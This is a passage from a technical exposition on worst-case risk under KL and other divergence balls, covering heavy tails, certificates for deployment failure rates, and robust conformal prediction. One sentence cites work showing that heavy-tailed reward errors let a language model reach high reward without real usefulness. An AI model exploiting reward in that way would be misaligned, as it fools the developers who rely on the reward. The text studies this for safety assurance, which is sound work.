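Because the increase in loss grows with the square root of the radius, even very small radii matter. A radius of 0.0001 nats, one five-hundredth of the radius in the example, still raises the average loss by about 8% in the worst case. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same square-root growth for smooth f-divergences. If an analyst fixes the penalty coefficient α instead of the radius, the increase is proportional to 1/α when α is large.

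### When the worst case is infinite

The formula gives a finite answer only if the exponential moment E_P[exp(s × loss)] is finite for some positive s. Such a loss is light-tailed on the right, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows. Bounded, normal and exponential losses all meet this condition. Wu, Leung and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* that lognormal and Student-t distributions, both common models of financial returns, fail this condition.

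Hu and Hong show that when the loss has no exponential moment, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. They prove this by tilting truncated versions of the loss and letting the truncation point grow, but a simpler shift gives a shorter proof. Assume losses are nonnegative, and let p(t) be the probability under P that the loss exceeds t.

1. For any number C, there are arbitrarily large values of t with t > C ln(1/p(t)). Otherwise p(t) would be at most exp(−t/C) for all large t, and the exponential moment would be finite for every s below 1/C.
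2. Take such a t, and raise the probability of a loss above t from p(t) to q = ρ/ln(1/p(t)). Scale down all other cases by a common factor. If t is large enough, q lies between p(t) and 1.
3. The divergence is q ln(q/p(t)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p(t))). The second term is at most zero because q is at least p(t), and the first is at most q ln(1/p(t)), which equals ρ. The new distribution is therefore in the ball.
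4. Its average loss is at least qt = ρt/ln(1/p(t)), which is greater than ρC. Since C can be any number, the worst-case risk has no upper limit.

The converse is immediate. If the exponential moment is finite for some s, setting α = 1/s in the formula gives a finite bound.

In this proof, the KL divergence needed to make an event of probability p more likely depends on ln(1/p). If the tail is exponential, ln(1/p(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the growth in the divergence needed cancels the growth in the loss. With a heavier tail, the loss grows faster than the divergence needed.

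Suppose the probability of a loss above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The mean loss is then 1.5 and the variance 0.75, so at ρ = 0.01 nats the variance approximation gives a worst-case average of 1.62. But a distribution in the same KL ball can give losses above one million a probability of 0.00024 instead of 10⁻¹⁸, which makes the average loss at least 241. Shifting probability to losses above one billion instead can make the average at least 160,000. So a finite variance is not enough to justify the approximation. Lam assumes a finite exponential moment, and Kuhn and colleagues assume a bounded loss in their version for general f-divergences.

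Whether the condition holds can depend on the loss function. If a model's prediction errors follow a Laplace distribution, the probability of an error larger than x falls like exp(−x). The worst-case average is then finite at every radius for the absolute error but infinite for the squared error.

Test data cannot show whether the worst-case average loss is finite. Every finite sample has a largest loss, so the formula always gives a finite number on the sample. In a million draws from the 1/t³ distribution, the largest loss is typically around 100, and we cannot tell from the sample how likely a loss of one million is.

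Heavy tails are less of an obstacle when the distribution does not shift. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) bounds the risk of unbounded, non-negative losses from independent samples of a single distribution. It requires a finite moment of some order above 1, but the variance may be infinite. The combination of a heavy tail and a KL ball makes the bound infinite. The same combination arises when developers fine-tune language models with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can allow arbitrarily high reward without any gain in usefulness.

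The worst-case risk is also infinite over any total variation ball of positive radius, because by Pinsker's inequality the ball contains a KL ball. Hu and Hong extend this argument to other distances that are small whenever the KL divergence is small, including the Hellinger distance.

Under a chi-square limit, the worst-case average loss is finite if the loss has finite variance. The shift that raises a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00024 has a chi-square divergence of about 58 billion, so any reasonable limit excludes it. Wu and colleagues recommend the Cressie-Read family for heavy-tailed returns. Members with β above 1 require only a finite moment of order β/(β − 1), which is the variance condition at β = 2. However, the finite result depends on a stronger assumption about the shift, which the analyst has to defend.

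### Unbounded harms and capped losses

For harms with a heavy tail, such as some market losses, a KL bound alone gives no guarantee about the average loss. The worst-case average is infinite at any positive radius, however small, and more test data does not change this. The shifts that make it infinite make some events hundreds of trillions of times more likely. The KL bound allows these shifts, so anyone who finds them absurd believes something more specific about the shift and should add it to the model.

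Hu and Hong suggest limiting the likelihood ratio as well. If no case can become more than c times as probable, the average of a non-negative loss can rise at most c-fold. With c = 10, the average in the 1/t³ example could not exceed 15.

A more common reply is that actual losses are finite, so the analyst can cap them. In the fire alarm example, an obvious cap is the house's value of 3,000,000 kroner. A capped loss always has a finite exponential moment, so its worst-case risk is finite.

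The worst-case risk may depend mostly on the cap. In the 1/t³ example, the average under P is 1.5 to many decimal places whether the cap is one million or one billion. But at ρ = 0.01, the worst-case risk is at least 241 with the lower cap and at least 160,000 with the higher one. The cap therefore needs a justification from outside the data, such as the limit in an insurance contract.

Capping the loss also treats all harms above the cap as equal. If the fire can spread and the cap is the value of one house, losing the whole street counts the same as losing one house. A company may cap its loss at the point of bankruptcy, but the people it has harmed can lose more than it can pay.

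The analyst also cannot easily add the missing part back. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes a standard method for heavy-tailed losses, which splits the loss at a cutoff, applies exponential inequalities below it and uses assumed tail probabilities to control the rest. This works when the data come from a single distribution, but in a KL ball the adversary can change those tail probabilities. The excess above the cutoff has no exponential moment either, so its worst-case average is infinite for any cutoff.

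A capped average is more informative alongside the worst-case probability that the loss exceeds the cap. The same formula gives this probability if the loss is replaced by 1 when it exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise.

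## The worst-case probability of a rare failure

Safety requirements often limit how frequently a model may fail, regardless of how severe each failure is. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the worst-case risk is the inflated failure probability, which is the largest probability that any Q in the KL ball gives to a failure that has probability p under P. It cannot exceed 1, so heavy tails are not a problem here, but for rare failures it can be thousands of times larger than p.

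### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

Suppose some Q in the ball gives the failure probability q. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between q and p is then at most ρ:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

Conversely, any q that satisfies this inequality is possible. If Q multiplies the probability of every failing case by q/p, and of every other case by (1 − q)/(1 − p), its divergence from P equals the left side of the inequality. The inflated failure probability is therefore the largest q between p and 1 that satisfies the inequality.

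Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove the reduction by averaging. For any Q in the ball, with likelihood ratio L, they replace L on each failure with its average over all failures, and on each success with its average over all successes.

- The probability of failure stays the same, because it depends only on p and the average of L over the failures.
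- The total probability stays at 1 for the same reason.
- The divergence cannot rise. L ln L is convex, so its value at an average of L is at most the average of its values.

For example, suppose a model fails on two kinds of scan, each of which has probability 5% under P. In deployment the first kind rises to 20%, the second stays at 5%, and the successes fall from 90% to 75%. The divergence is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0 + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.9) ≈ 0.141 nats. Averaging the two deployment failure probabilities gives each kind 12.5%. The model still fails on 25% of cases, but the divergence is now only 0.092 nats. An adversary who favours one kind of failure over the other therefore uses more divergence than necessary to reach the same failure rate.

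The inflated probability depends on the model only through p, so it is the same whether the failures are scattered or all come from one clinic. The proof works for every f-divergence because it uses only convexity.

### The size of the inflation

The left side of the inequality rises steadily from 0 at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1, so a computer can find the largest q by repeatedly halving an interval. If ρ is at least ln(1/p), the ball contains a Q under which the model always fails. For p = 1%, this takes 4.6 nats. Smaller radii give these inflated failure probabilities:

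| Failure rate under P | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.38% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| one in a billion | 0.079% | 0.68% | 5.9% |

As a check on one entry, p = 1% and q = 8.05% give a first term of 0.0805 × ln 8.05 ≈ 0.168 and a second term of 0.9195 × ln(0.9195/0.99) ≈ −0.068, which add up to 0.100 nats.

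At a radius of 0.1, reducing the failure rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to one in a million, lowers the worst-case probability only from 2.3% to 1.2%. Reducing the radius to 0.01 at a failure rate of one in a million would lower it further, to 0.16%. For a model that already fails very rarely, evidence for a smaller radius therefore improves the guarantee more than a further reduction in failures.

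The shift behind the 1.2% makes failures about 12,000 times more likely, but a shift this large can happen. Suppose a model fails only on scans from one type of scanner, which produced one in a million training scans. If a hospital buys a few of these scanners and they produce 1.2% of its scans, the divergence is about 0.1 nats and the model fails on 1.2% of cases.

The hundredfold improvement can still be useful in deployment, because the table lets the adversary choose a different Q for each model. Suppose the new model fails on only one in a hundred of the cases that the old one failed on. The Q that raises the old model's failure rate from 0.01% to 2.3%, by making all its failures equally more likely, gives the new model a rate of about 0.023%. The new model's rate reaches 1.2% only under a different Q that targets its remaining failures. An analyst may know that deployment will not single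 out those failures, but the KL bound does not include that information.

The ranking of models also stays the same. Because the worst-case probability rises with p, the decision with the lowest failure probability under P also has the lowest worst-case probability at every radius, as Hu and Hong find. Ties appear only when the ball is so large that the worst-case probability is 1 for every decision.

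### The logarithmic limit

For a fixed radius, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the inflated probability approaches ρ/ln(1/p) as p goes to zero. The derivation has three steps.

1. As p shrinks, q must shrink too. Otherwise q ln(q/p) would grow without limit, while the second term of the divergence can't fall below −1/e, about −0.37.
2. At the largest q the divergence equals ρ. Separating ln(1/p) from the rest gives ρ = q ln(1/p) + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).
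3. As p and q go to zero, the last three terms vanish. This leaves q ln(1/p) ≈ ρ.

Halving this limit requires squaring p, for example going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million.

The limit is a poor approximation at realistic failure rates. It always underestimates the worst-case failure probability q, because the terms that vanish in step 3 have a negative sum. At ρ = 0.1 and p = one in a million, it gives 0.72%, whereas the exact value is 1.2%. At this radius, the limit comes within 10% of the exact value only when p falls to around 10⁻³³.

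A lemma in *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) leads to a formula that is safe at every p. By the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, the second term of the divergence is at least −(q − p), so

q (ln(q/p) − 1) ≤ ρ.

The largest q that satisfies this is ρ/W(ρ/(ep)). Here e is about 2.718 and W is the Lambert function, so W(x) is the number w that satisfies we^w = x. At ρ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the formula gives 8.6%, slightly above the exact 8.1%. For p = 0.01% and below, it agrees with the exact value to within 0.3%.

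The inequality also shows why a low failure rate under P gives so little protection. Each unit of probability that Q places on failures adds about ln(q/p) − 1 nats to the divergence. At ρ = 0.1, this is 4.4 nats if the failure rate under P is 0.01% and 8.4 nats if it is one in a million, so making failures a hundred times rarer less than doubles the divergence added per unit.

The inflated probability is zero at p = 0 for any radius, but its slope there is infinite. The earlier distinction between impossible and extremely rare inputs therefore matters just as much for failures.

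### Chi-square balls and the meaning of equal radii

For two outcomes, half the chi-square divergence is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). If the analyst limits this quantity to ρ, solving for q gives

q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

or 1 if the right side is larger. Aigner-Horev and colleagues use this half-size version, because it belongs to the Cressie-Read family. Some papers omit the half, and their radius for the same set is then twice as large. At ρ = 0.1 the two balls give the following results.

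| Failure rate under P | Worst case, KL | Worst case, half chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.46% |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | 0.045% |

In the chi-square ball, a hundredfold improvement in testing improves the guarantee for rare failures about tenfold. For a Cressie-Read divergence of any fixed order k above 1, the inflated probability shrinks in proportion to p^(1 − 1/k). A hundredfold improvement in testing therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of about 4.6 at k = 1.5 and about 22 at k = 3. A logarithm replaces the power of p only at k = 1, which is KL. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect that learning under a KL ball may also need far more data, but leave the question open.

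The chi-square guarantee looks better mainly because its assumption is stronger. Among the shifts in the KL column that use the full 0.1 nats, the half chi-square divergence is 0.14 for the shift from 10% to 25.7%, but 71 for the shift from one in a million to 1.2%. No single factor converts one divergence to the other, so comparing two guarantees at "radius 0.1" doesn't show which method is less conservative. The comparison is fair only if both radii come from the same evidence about the shift.

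A chi-square limit can be converted to a KL limit, but the resulting risk bound is looser. Hu and Hong cite the inequality KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-square), where chi-square is the full divergence. A half chi-square limit of 0.1 is a full limit of 0.2, so it implies a KL limit of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 nats. For a one-in-a-million failure, the worst-case probability under this KL limit is 2.0%, about 45 times the 0.045% under the chi-square limit itself. An analyst with evidence for a chi-square limit should therefore use it directly. The reverse conversion is impossible because a KL limit does not imply any finite chi-square limit.

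### Robust chance constraints

A chance constraint requires a decision to keep the probability of failure below a chosen level b. A grid operator might, for example, accept a power shortage in at most 5% of hours. The robust version demands this for every Q in the ball. Because the inflated probability rises with p, it stays at or below b exactly when p is at or below some stricter level s, which solves

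b ln(b/s) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − s)) = ρ.

A robust chance constraint is therefore an ordinary chance constraint at level s. Hu and Hong derive this from the formula for the worst-case average loss, and Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, prove a version for general f-divergences. The analyst can compute s once, by bisection, and then solve the ordinary problem with existing methods for chance constraints.

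The first two columns below give Hu and Hong's values, rounded, with a small correction to the last entry for 5%. The third column gives the solutions of the same equation for a target of 1%.

| Radius | Level needed for 10% | Level needed for 5% | Level needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 0.81% | 0.0025% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.27% | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 7 × 10⁴⁵ |

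A stricter level exists for every radius, so a KL constraint can always be met in principle. But for a total variation ball, Jiang and Guan's result amounts to subtracting the radius from the target b, so no model can meet a target below the radius.

In practice the KL levels can be just as unattainable. A lemma in *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) implies that

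s ≥ exp(−(ρ + h(b))/b), where h(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b).

A model whose failure rate under P is at or below the right side meets the robust constraint, and for small s the formula is almost exact. Because the target b divides the exponent, a small b requires an extremely low failure rate under P. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.1% at radius 0.1, a model would have to fail at most about once in 7 × 10⁴⁶ cases under P. At radius 0.01, the same target allows at most about one failure in 60 million cases. No ordinary test could verify the first rate, and verifying the second would require a huge test.

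Jiang and Guan tried the approach on portfolios of four assets, drawn at random from a list of 30 and traded from 2008 to 2011. Over 100 repetitions, the KL-robust portfolios finished with an average wealth of 1.12 per unit invested and a 10th percentile of 0.97. Portfolios chosen for their past average return finished with an average of 0.99 and a 10th percentile of 0.50. The experiment did not include an ordinary chance constraint at the original level, so it cannot separate the effect of the KL adjustment from the effect of having a chance constraint at all.

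### A tiny divergence with a distant tail

The guarantees so far concern the probability of a fixed failure, but a developer may instead want to forecast how bad the worst case will be among a very large number of uses. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study such forecasts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Each input gets a risk score, such as a transformed probability of a harmful answer, that measures how close the model comes to failing on it. The forecaster fits a line to the highest scores in an evaluation set and extends it to the much larger number of inputs in deployment. This gives an estimate of the one-in-N score, which one input in N exceeds.

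Their appendix shows that a small KL divergence between evaluation and deployment scores does not guarantee that the two one-in-N scores are close for every N. For any divergence limit above zero and any gap D, they construct a pair of distributions that satisfies the limit and has one-in-N scores at least D apart, once N is large enough.

In evaluation, the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), so the one-in-N score is ln N. In deployment, a fraction 2/N of inputs comes from the same distribution shifted up by ln N + D, and the rest come from the original distribution. At least two in N deployment inputs therefore score above ln N + D, so the one-in-N score is at least D higher than in evaluation.

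The divergence nevertheless goes to zero as N grows. The likelihood ratio is slightly below 1 for scores up to ln N + D and at most 1 + 2e^D for higher scores. These higher scores have a probability of at most 3/N in deployment, so the KL divergence is at most (3/N) ln(1 + 2e^D). For N = 1 million and D = 5, the one-in-N score rises from 13.8 to at least 18.8, while the divergence is below 0.00002 nats. The Wasserstein distance between the score distributions is also small, at most 0.00004.

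The chain rule resolves much of the paradox. The exact divergence in this example is about 9.4 millionths of a nat per input, which adds up to 9.4 nats over a million independent inputs, so the deployment as a whole differs greatly from a million draws from P. The expected number of inputs with a score above 18.8 rises from 0.007 to 2. Two inputs in a million barely change the average of a bounded loss, but they may matter more than all the others if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

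The construction rules out any guarantee of the form "if KL is below this limit, the one-in-N score moves by less than D, whatever N is". Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it doesn't rule out a sufficiently conservative forecast, or show that every method fails at a fixed deployment size. In their proposition, the divergence limit is fixed before N is chosen.

With N fixed, a KL bound does limit the movement of the one-in-N score. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case quantile over a KL ball is an ordinary quantile at the stricter level s, here with b = 1/N. For the exponential scores of the construction, inserting s = exp(−D)/N into the equation for s gives

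ρ ≈ (D − 1 + exp(−D))/N.

With a radius of one millionth of a nat, the one-in-a-million score can therefore rise by at most 1.8, while the one-in-100-million score can rise by about 101. A KL bound for rare extremes is informative only if the radius is comparable to 1/N or smaller.

Rare clusters of risky inputs also appear in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. In one, language models had to keep a password secret, and the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the data. Most evaluation sets of 44 prompts contained none of them, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. When the evaluation sets contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets contained only the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. This second experiment does not test the small-KL case, because evaluation excluded all the deployment prompts and KL was therefore infinite.

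Bounding the tail probabilities directly gives much stronger control. If, for every high score t, the probability of exceeding t in deployment is at most m times the probability in evaluation, then the one-in-N deployment score is at most the one-in-mN evaluation score. With m = 10, the one-in-a-million score in deployment is no higher than the one-in-ten-million score in evaluation. The example with D = 5 violates the condition for m = 10, since its ratio in the upper tail is about 298.

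The same assumption makes it worthwhile again to reduce a model's failure probability p. As with the earlier limit on the likelihood ratio, the deployment probability of a failure is at most mp, so the bound shrinks in proportion to p. For a one-in-a-million failure at ρ = 0.1, adding a limit of m = 100 lowers the guarantee from 1.2% to 0.01%. Evidence for such a limit is hard to obtain in the tails, where the limit matters most. Developers with scored samples from both distributions can compare the tails only up to the rarest scores that both samples contain, and they have to assume that the limit holds beyond that point.

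## Guarantees for a model that is already trained

The inflated failure probability depends on p, the failure rate under the training distribution P. A developer can only estimate p from test cases, and the sample may by chance contain too few failures. A certificate combines a confidence limit on p with an assumed limit on the shift to give an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

### The certificate, premise by premise

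1. The developer fixes the model and then draws n independent test cases from P.
2. The developer computes a limit p_max from the test results by a method that gives p_max ≥ p with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 5%.
3. The deployment distribution Q satisfies KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ.
4. At a fixed radius, the inflated failure probability never falls when p rises.
5. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate in deployment is at most the inflated failure probability computed from p_max.

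The usual choice for p_max is the Clopper-Pearson limit, the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer has probability δ. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify control policies from simulated episodes. If no test case fails, p_max satisfies (1 − p_max)ⁿ = δ, so it is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a derivative that implies the monotonicity premise. With q fixed, the divergence of q from p changes with p at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when q is above p. Raising p therefore lowers the divergence of every such q, so a larger q fits within the same radius.

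Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, p is at most 0.03%. With ρ = 0.05, the inflated probability is 1.65%, because

0.0165 × ln(0.0165/0.0003) + 0.9835 × ln(0.9835/0.9997) ≈ 0.066 − 0.016 = 0.050 nats.

Three failures in the 10,000 tests would raise p_max to 0.078% and the limit for deployment to 2.1%.

### What the 95% covers

The 95% refers to the random draw of the test cases. If many developers ran such tests, at most about one in twenty would compute a p_max below the true p. Whenever p_max is at least p, the limit holds for every Q in the ball at once. It therefore still holds if an adversary chooses Q from the ball after seeing the model and the test results.

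The chance that the shift exceeds ρ is not part of δ. A developer who thinks there is a 20% chance of a larger shift can be only 75% confident in the limit on deployment failures, however large the test is. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same point about software that flags machine-written text. A numerical certificate needs a justified limit on the shift, and a small sample from deployment does not provide one if the documents can be of any kind.

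δ also assumes that the developer tests one fixed model. If the developer tests ten versions on the same cases and keeps the best, each version needs its own limit at δ/10. With no failures in 10,000 tests, p_max then rises from 0.03% to 0.053%, and the limit for deployment at ρ = 0.05 rises from 1.65% to 1.91%. That is a small price compared with the effect of the radius.

### How many tests a target requires

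A developer can also work backwards from a target failure rate in deployment, such as 1%. The developer first finds the stricter level that p must meet, as for a robust chance constraint, and then the number of tests needed to show with 95% confidence that p meets it.

| Radius | Highest permissible p | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
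| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025% | 120,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 million | 18 million | 28 million |

At this target, each additional 0.01 nats multiplies the number of tests by about e (2.7). At a target of 0.1%, an additional 0.001 nats has the same effect.

A model must also be much better than the permitted level to have a good chance of passing. To have an even chance of completing 120,000 tests without a failure, it must fail no more than about once in 173,000 cases.

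Human reviewers cannot label 18 million cases, but an automatic checker might be able to. Another option is to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes such a method for harmful outputs of language models. An estimate can replace the test count in the certificate only if it comes with a valid upper confidence limit.

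### Conformal prediction

If a model fails too often to certify, the developer can let it give a set of answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and collaborators introduced, determines how many answers the set needs. The model then fails only when the correct answer is missing from the set.

The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

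1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly. For a temperature forecast, the score can be the distance between the answer and the forecast.
2. Collect calibration cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Choose one of these scores as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

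With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among all the scores. It has one of the 90 lowest ranks with probability 90%, so the set contains the correct answer with at least that probability. The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution. It holds for any model, but a poor model produces large sets.

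The guarantee is weaker than the certificate in one respect, because the 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as new cases. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, where there is a 48% chance of drawing a calibration sample for which the sets miss more than 10% of new answers. A stricter threshold can make the coverage hold with high probability over the calibration sample, as in the certificate. The paper extends this to a growing calibration sample, so that the guarantee holds at every sample size simultaneously.

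### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

The ranking argument fails when deployment cases come from another distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaces the threshold with a worst-case quantile. For a target of 90%, this is the highest value that the 90% quantile of the score can take under any distribution in an f-divergence ball. By the data-processing inequality, it is enough to consider distributions of the score rather than of whole cases.

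As in Hu and Hong's result for KL balls, the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile at a stricter level, whatever the distribution of the scores. To guarantee 90% coverage throughout a KL ball of radius 0.05, the failure rate under P must be at most 3.1%, so the developer uses the 96.9% quantile. If forecast errors are normal, the interval extends 2.15 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.64, so it is 31% wider.

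Cauchois and colleagues prove a coverage theorem for finite samples. Let the threshold be the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, where k is n times the stricter level, rounded up. Before any shift, the average probability of missing the answer is at most 1 − k/(n + 1). Under the theorem, coverage in deployment is at least 1 minus the inflated value of this probability, computed at the divergence that actually occurs. The bound still holds after averaging over calibration samples because the inflated probability is a concave function of p, so its average is at most its value at the average p.

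With 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 90% and ρ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees 89.9%. The 0.1-point shortfall comes from the finite sample, and a slightly higher threshold removes it. If the shift is 0.1 nats instead of 0.05, the guarantee falls to about 86%, so a moderate error in the radius does not make it worthless.

Higher coverage targets need much more calibration data. For 99% coverage at ρ = 0.1, the stricter level allows only one failure in 6 million cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the theorem guarantees only 96.3% coverage.

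The next table shows how many of 500 calibration scores may lie above the threshold under each of the two kinds of guarantee, accounting for the shift, when the target is 90% coverage. For 90% confidence, it uses a correction by John Duchi that Hultberg and colleagues quote.

| Guarantee | No shift | KL up to 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration samples | 49 | 14 |
| With 90% confidence in the sample | 32 | 3 |

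### Estimating a plausible shift from the validation data

Cauchois and colleagues also propose procedures for choosing the radius, which they call well motivated but heuristic. They reason that future data may vary about as much as different parts of the present data do. One procedure draws many random directions in input space. Along each direction, it searches for the band of inputs with the worst coverage, among bands containing at least a chosen share of the data, such as one third. It then raises the threshold until even the worst band reaches the target coverage in most directions, for example 95% of them, and converts this threshold into a radius. A faster procedure fits a regression of the score on the inputs and searches only along the direction in which the scores rise most.

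The resulting radius can be much smaller than the divergence of the shifts it covers. For example, restricting deployment to one third of the inputs produces a KL divergence of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. Guaranteeing 95% coverage over a KL ball of that radius would require a failure rate under P of at most about one in 185 billion. The procedure avoids this requirement because it protects against shifts toward a band of inputs, not against an adversary who selects the failures. If the future shift does not resemble a shift of this kind, only the guarantee at the smaller radius remains.

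Cauchois and colleagues reweighted test data from nine regression problems along the main direction of variation in the inputs. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals often fell below the 95% target, even after small shifts. Robust intervals with a chi-square radius of 0.01 brought average coverage above the target on five datasets where the ordinary intervals had failed. On one of these, the airfoil data, the divergence was 3.65, so the intervals met the target under a shift far larger than the theorem allows. The results with KL were similar.

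The best-known experiments used new test images that other researchers had collected for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the correct labels instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. Robust sets based on chi-square divergence had higher coverage with all three methods of choosing the radius, and they were not much larger. These figures are dated because they describe ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, but the coverage theorem applies to any model.

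### Robust conformal methods in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work measures the shift by how far scores or inputs move. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new score distributions, multiplied by the highest density of the old scores. It also shows how to use unlabelled deployment data.

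*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares several methods on artificially corrupted ImageNet images. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 90% coverage target at every level of corruption. The robust methods had higher coverage, but it also declined as corruption worsened, and the shift eventually exceeded any fixed allowance. A larger allowance raises coverage only by enlarging the prediction sets.

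If the likelihood ratio between deployment and training is known, the developer can reweight the calibration cases instead of preparing for the worst case. Hultberg and colleagues do this for their growing samples. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, do it for losses other than a missing answer, including losses that may rise when the set grows. With such losses, choosing the threshold from the data can push the average loss above its target even without a shift, by up to 0.018 for 100 candidate thresholds, 10,000 cases and a loss between 0 and 1.

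Vehicle planning software can use prediction sets to keep a safe distance. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The planner predicts the obstacles' paths and avoids a region around each predicted position. The score is the largest scaled prediction error over all time steps, forecast lengths and obstacles, so a single threshold covers the whole run.

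The experiments compared planners with a target of 90% coverage in ten environments, created by changing the obstacles' speeds and destinations. A planner calibrated on the original environment often violated the safety constraint when it planned only once, at the start. Another planner used a generative model to produce synthetic calibration scores for the conditions it observed, but still violated the constraint. Adding a margin for the generative model's error produced nearly perfect safety and the target coverage in all ten environments, including five that had supplied no data for training the model. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even where coverage was poor.

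Rahaman and colleagues describe an f-divergence margin based on the work of Cauchois and colleagues, but their experiments used a Wasserstein distance. They estimated this distance either from some trajectories in the new environment or from a bound on the generative model's error. For conditions without data, they pooled data from the most similar known conditions, so the guarantee there depends on this substitution. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a permissible path at every step, which becomes harder as the regions grow.

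*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the f-divergence margin to monitor a controller, and a backup takes over if any path in the prediction set would violate a safety rule. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the radius of the KL ball itself, so that the ball contains, with a chosen probability, the distribution that the model infers from a new observation. This guarantee requires new observations to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so it does not cover an unforeseen change in their source.

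### Learning algorithms that may return no model

A safety test can also be part of the learning algorithm. Philip Thomas and colleagues published the Seldonian framework for such algorithms in 2019. The user chooses a quantity that is above zero when behaviour is unsafe, such as the failure rate minus 5%, and sets the permitted error probability δ. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute an upper confidence limit on this quantity. If the limit is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

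The guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, over the random draw of all its data. Among the models it returns, the unsafe share can be larger than δ. With δ = 0.05, if every candidate in some application is unsafe, up to 5% of runs may still pass the test, and every model returned will be unsafe. The same caution applies when a company runs many certificates and publishes only the successful ones.

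Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, extends the safety test to deployment populations that differ from the training population. One version limits the change in the shares of demographic groups and assumes that nothing changes within a group. The other limits KL(Q||P) and computes the largest average harm possible after the shift, across all distributions of harm consistent with the upper confidence limit on the average harm under P. For a binary harm, this calculation gives the certificate with the numbered premises.

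The same method also certifies the average of a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Among such losses with a given average, one that takes only the values 0 and 1 has the largest worst-case average. A confidence limit of 0.03% on the average loss therefore gives the same worst-case bound of 1.65% at ρ = 0.05 as a limit of 0.03% on a failure rate. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) applies a KL ball to the average improvement of one fitted predictor over another, to check whether this average remains positive after a shift. It uses the variance of the improvement to get a more informative limit.

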